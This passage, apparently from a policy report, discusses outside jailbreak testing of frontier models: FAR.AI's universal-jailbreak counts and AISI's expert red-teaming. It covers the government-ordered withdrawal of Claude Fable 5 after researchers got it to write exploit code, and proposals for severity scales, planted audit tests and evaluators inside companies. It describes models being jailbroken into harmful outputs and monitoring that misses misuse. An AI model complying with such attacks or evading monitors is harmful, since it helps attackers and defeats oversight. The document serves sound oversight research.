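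### What outside testers have found

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models for FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They built 1,500 attacks from mostly public techniques. They made 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking.

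| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks. The true figures could be higher, because the automated scorer missed about 24% of the successes in a human-labelled sample. But Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the models' dangerous instructions were correct. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so the zeros are weak evidence that a patient expert would fail. The results also cover only the models tested, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all since released newer ones.

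The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses experts who can spend days testing one model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found weaknesses in every system it had tested, though one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. The institute passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

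On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, AISI's Xander Davies wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal cyber jailbreak. The team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, after two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps as an agent. Fable 5 resisted all of FAR.AI's prepared attacks, but experts who worked on it directly partly succeeded.

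These tests don't measure how often people use jailbreaks. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok with one method and 385 with another, and the difference came from the method, not from a change in Grok's users. People may never misuse a jailbreak that a researcher reports only to the developer, but thousands may try a much weaker one within hours if someone posts it on a popular forum.

After somebody reports a jailbreak, a developer could search its stored traffic to learn more about the jailbreak's actual use. If it found the jailbreak in 40 accounts over the past 30 days, that would be a minimum, because the search would miss people who had reworded it or used it before the records began. Outsiders can't do this search because they don't have the traffic.

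### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for trusted security partners. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report alarmed the US Commerce Department, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited by SiliconANGLE.

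At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. It couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had described the evidence only verbally.

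Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify withdrawing a model. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, argued that nobody had bypassed anything, because defenders should use such a model to find and fix bugs. She and more than 100 other security leaders asked the government to reverse the order, according to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*.

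Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic fixed a specific jailbreak in less than three weeks, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google. However, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also blocks more of its customers' harmless coding requests.

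The episode is poor evidence about Anthropic's monitoring. Amazon's researchers weren't criminals trying to stay hidden, and Anthropic didn't say in either of its two accounts whether its monitors had flagged the researchers' prompts.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened its cyber reporting programme and proposed a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 to 4. The Anthropic draft combines scores for four things:

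- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

Graders may raise the resulting level but not lower it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a publicly shared prompt that unlocks many kinds of attack would rate 4, while one that produces an example from common tutorials would rate 0.

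A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new automatically rates 0. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would get that rating, even though it led the government to force the model off the market. The rating also depends on what other models can do, so a competitor's weak safeguards can make a jailbreak of Claude look less severe. Comparing with other models is reasonable for estimating the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it makes the rating less useful for judging whether a company's safeguards work.

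### A clearinghouse for reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to accept jailbreak reports, grade them consistently and warn every affected developer at once. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, has done similar work since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

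A clearinghouse could publish the number and severity of reported jailbreaks for each model, and how long each fix took. It would need only researchers' reports and the developer's cooperation, not access to the developer's traffic. But developers can ignore it, and it can't count jailbreaks that nobody reports. A collection of working jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons would also be very attractive to thieves.

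The Frontier Model Forum warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties. A jailbreak alone doesn't trigger a reporting duty under the three state laws, but it could if lawmakers broaden the definition of a reportable incident.

### Planted tests run by auditors

Auditors could test a developer's detection by secretly misusing the model themselves, instead of leaving such tests to the developer. They would need ordinary accounts and, after the test, access to the developer's alerts and enforcement records. One or two people at the company would have to know about the test, to prevent a needless call to the police, but the company's investigators couldn't know.

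Suppose auditors run 50 such accounts for a month. The monitor flags 45, staff read the alerts for 20, and the company bans 15, typically on the twelfth day. The company could truthfully advertise that it detected 90% of the accounts, even though its staff read the alerts for only 40% and it banned only 30%. Auditors with access to the records could publish all three figures.

The main objection is that realistic tests can be dangerous. An auditor can send phishing emails to an invented bank, but shouldn't collect working instructions for a nerve agent to test whether the developer notices. Safer tests may look less like real misuse, which makes the catch rate less reliable.

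Outsiders could start testing whether developers detect misuse without special access. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts for its leaderboard, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. In future rounds, it could also record whether and when each company suspended its accounts. This test would work only if the companies hadn't agreed to leave those accounts alone, and it would reveal suspensions but not alerts that staff had ignored.

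### Published times to detect and fix

Developers could also publish how long they take to notice misuse and to fix reported jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of 30 days for sharing details of serious flaws that the company finds in other organisations' software, and 45 days for other flaws, though a patch can change the date. Anthropic has promised to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks of its own models, but *Redeploying Fable 5* gives no deadline for fixing them.

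Outsiders can fairly easily check how long a company took to fix a jailbreak if the person who reported it records the date of the report and retries the jailbreak later. Without such a check, the company can choose a start date that makes the fix look faster. For example, if a researcher emails a jailbreak on March 1, staff confirm it on March 25, and the company blocks it on March 27, the fix took 26 days from the email but only two from the confirmation. The company might also have blocked only the exact prompt, so a slightly reworded version still works.

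Time to detection is harder to check because outsiders usually don't know when the misuse began. An auditor would need the developer's logs, and the published figure would still leave out any misuse the developer never found. Planted tests avoid both problems because the auditors know when each test started and which ones the developer missed.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators working inside a developer could look for cases the developer missed. They could choose past weeks at random, check what staff did about each alert, and review some traffic that no monitor had flagged. No federal law requires this yet.

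Anthropic has promised US evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside them. This should help the evaluators find jailbreaks before release, but they won't learn from it whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts six months after release.

There is some evidence that outside scrutiny of a company's records works. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in because it was collecting transcripts for METR, and the researchers who visited OpenAI found the falsified transcripts. However, both companies had agreed to cooperate.

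Permanent government access raises harder problems. Evaluators might read private conversations, and US courts could treat some of that reading as a government search. Companies may also fear that an evaluator's early suspicion will lead to another order like the one against Fable 5 before anyone has tested the evidence. That fear would give their staff a reason to write less down.

Evaluators could start with records of how staff handled alerts, and open the underlying conversations only when those records don't explain a decision. They would see much less private text this way, but would also miss misuse that never caused an alert.
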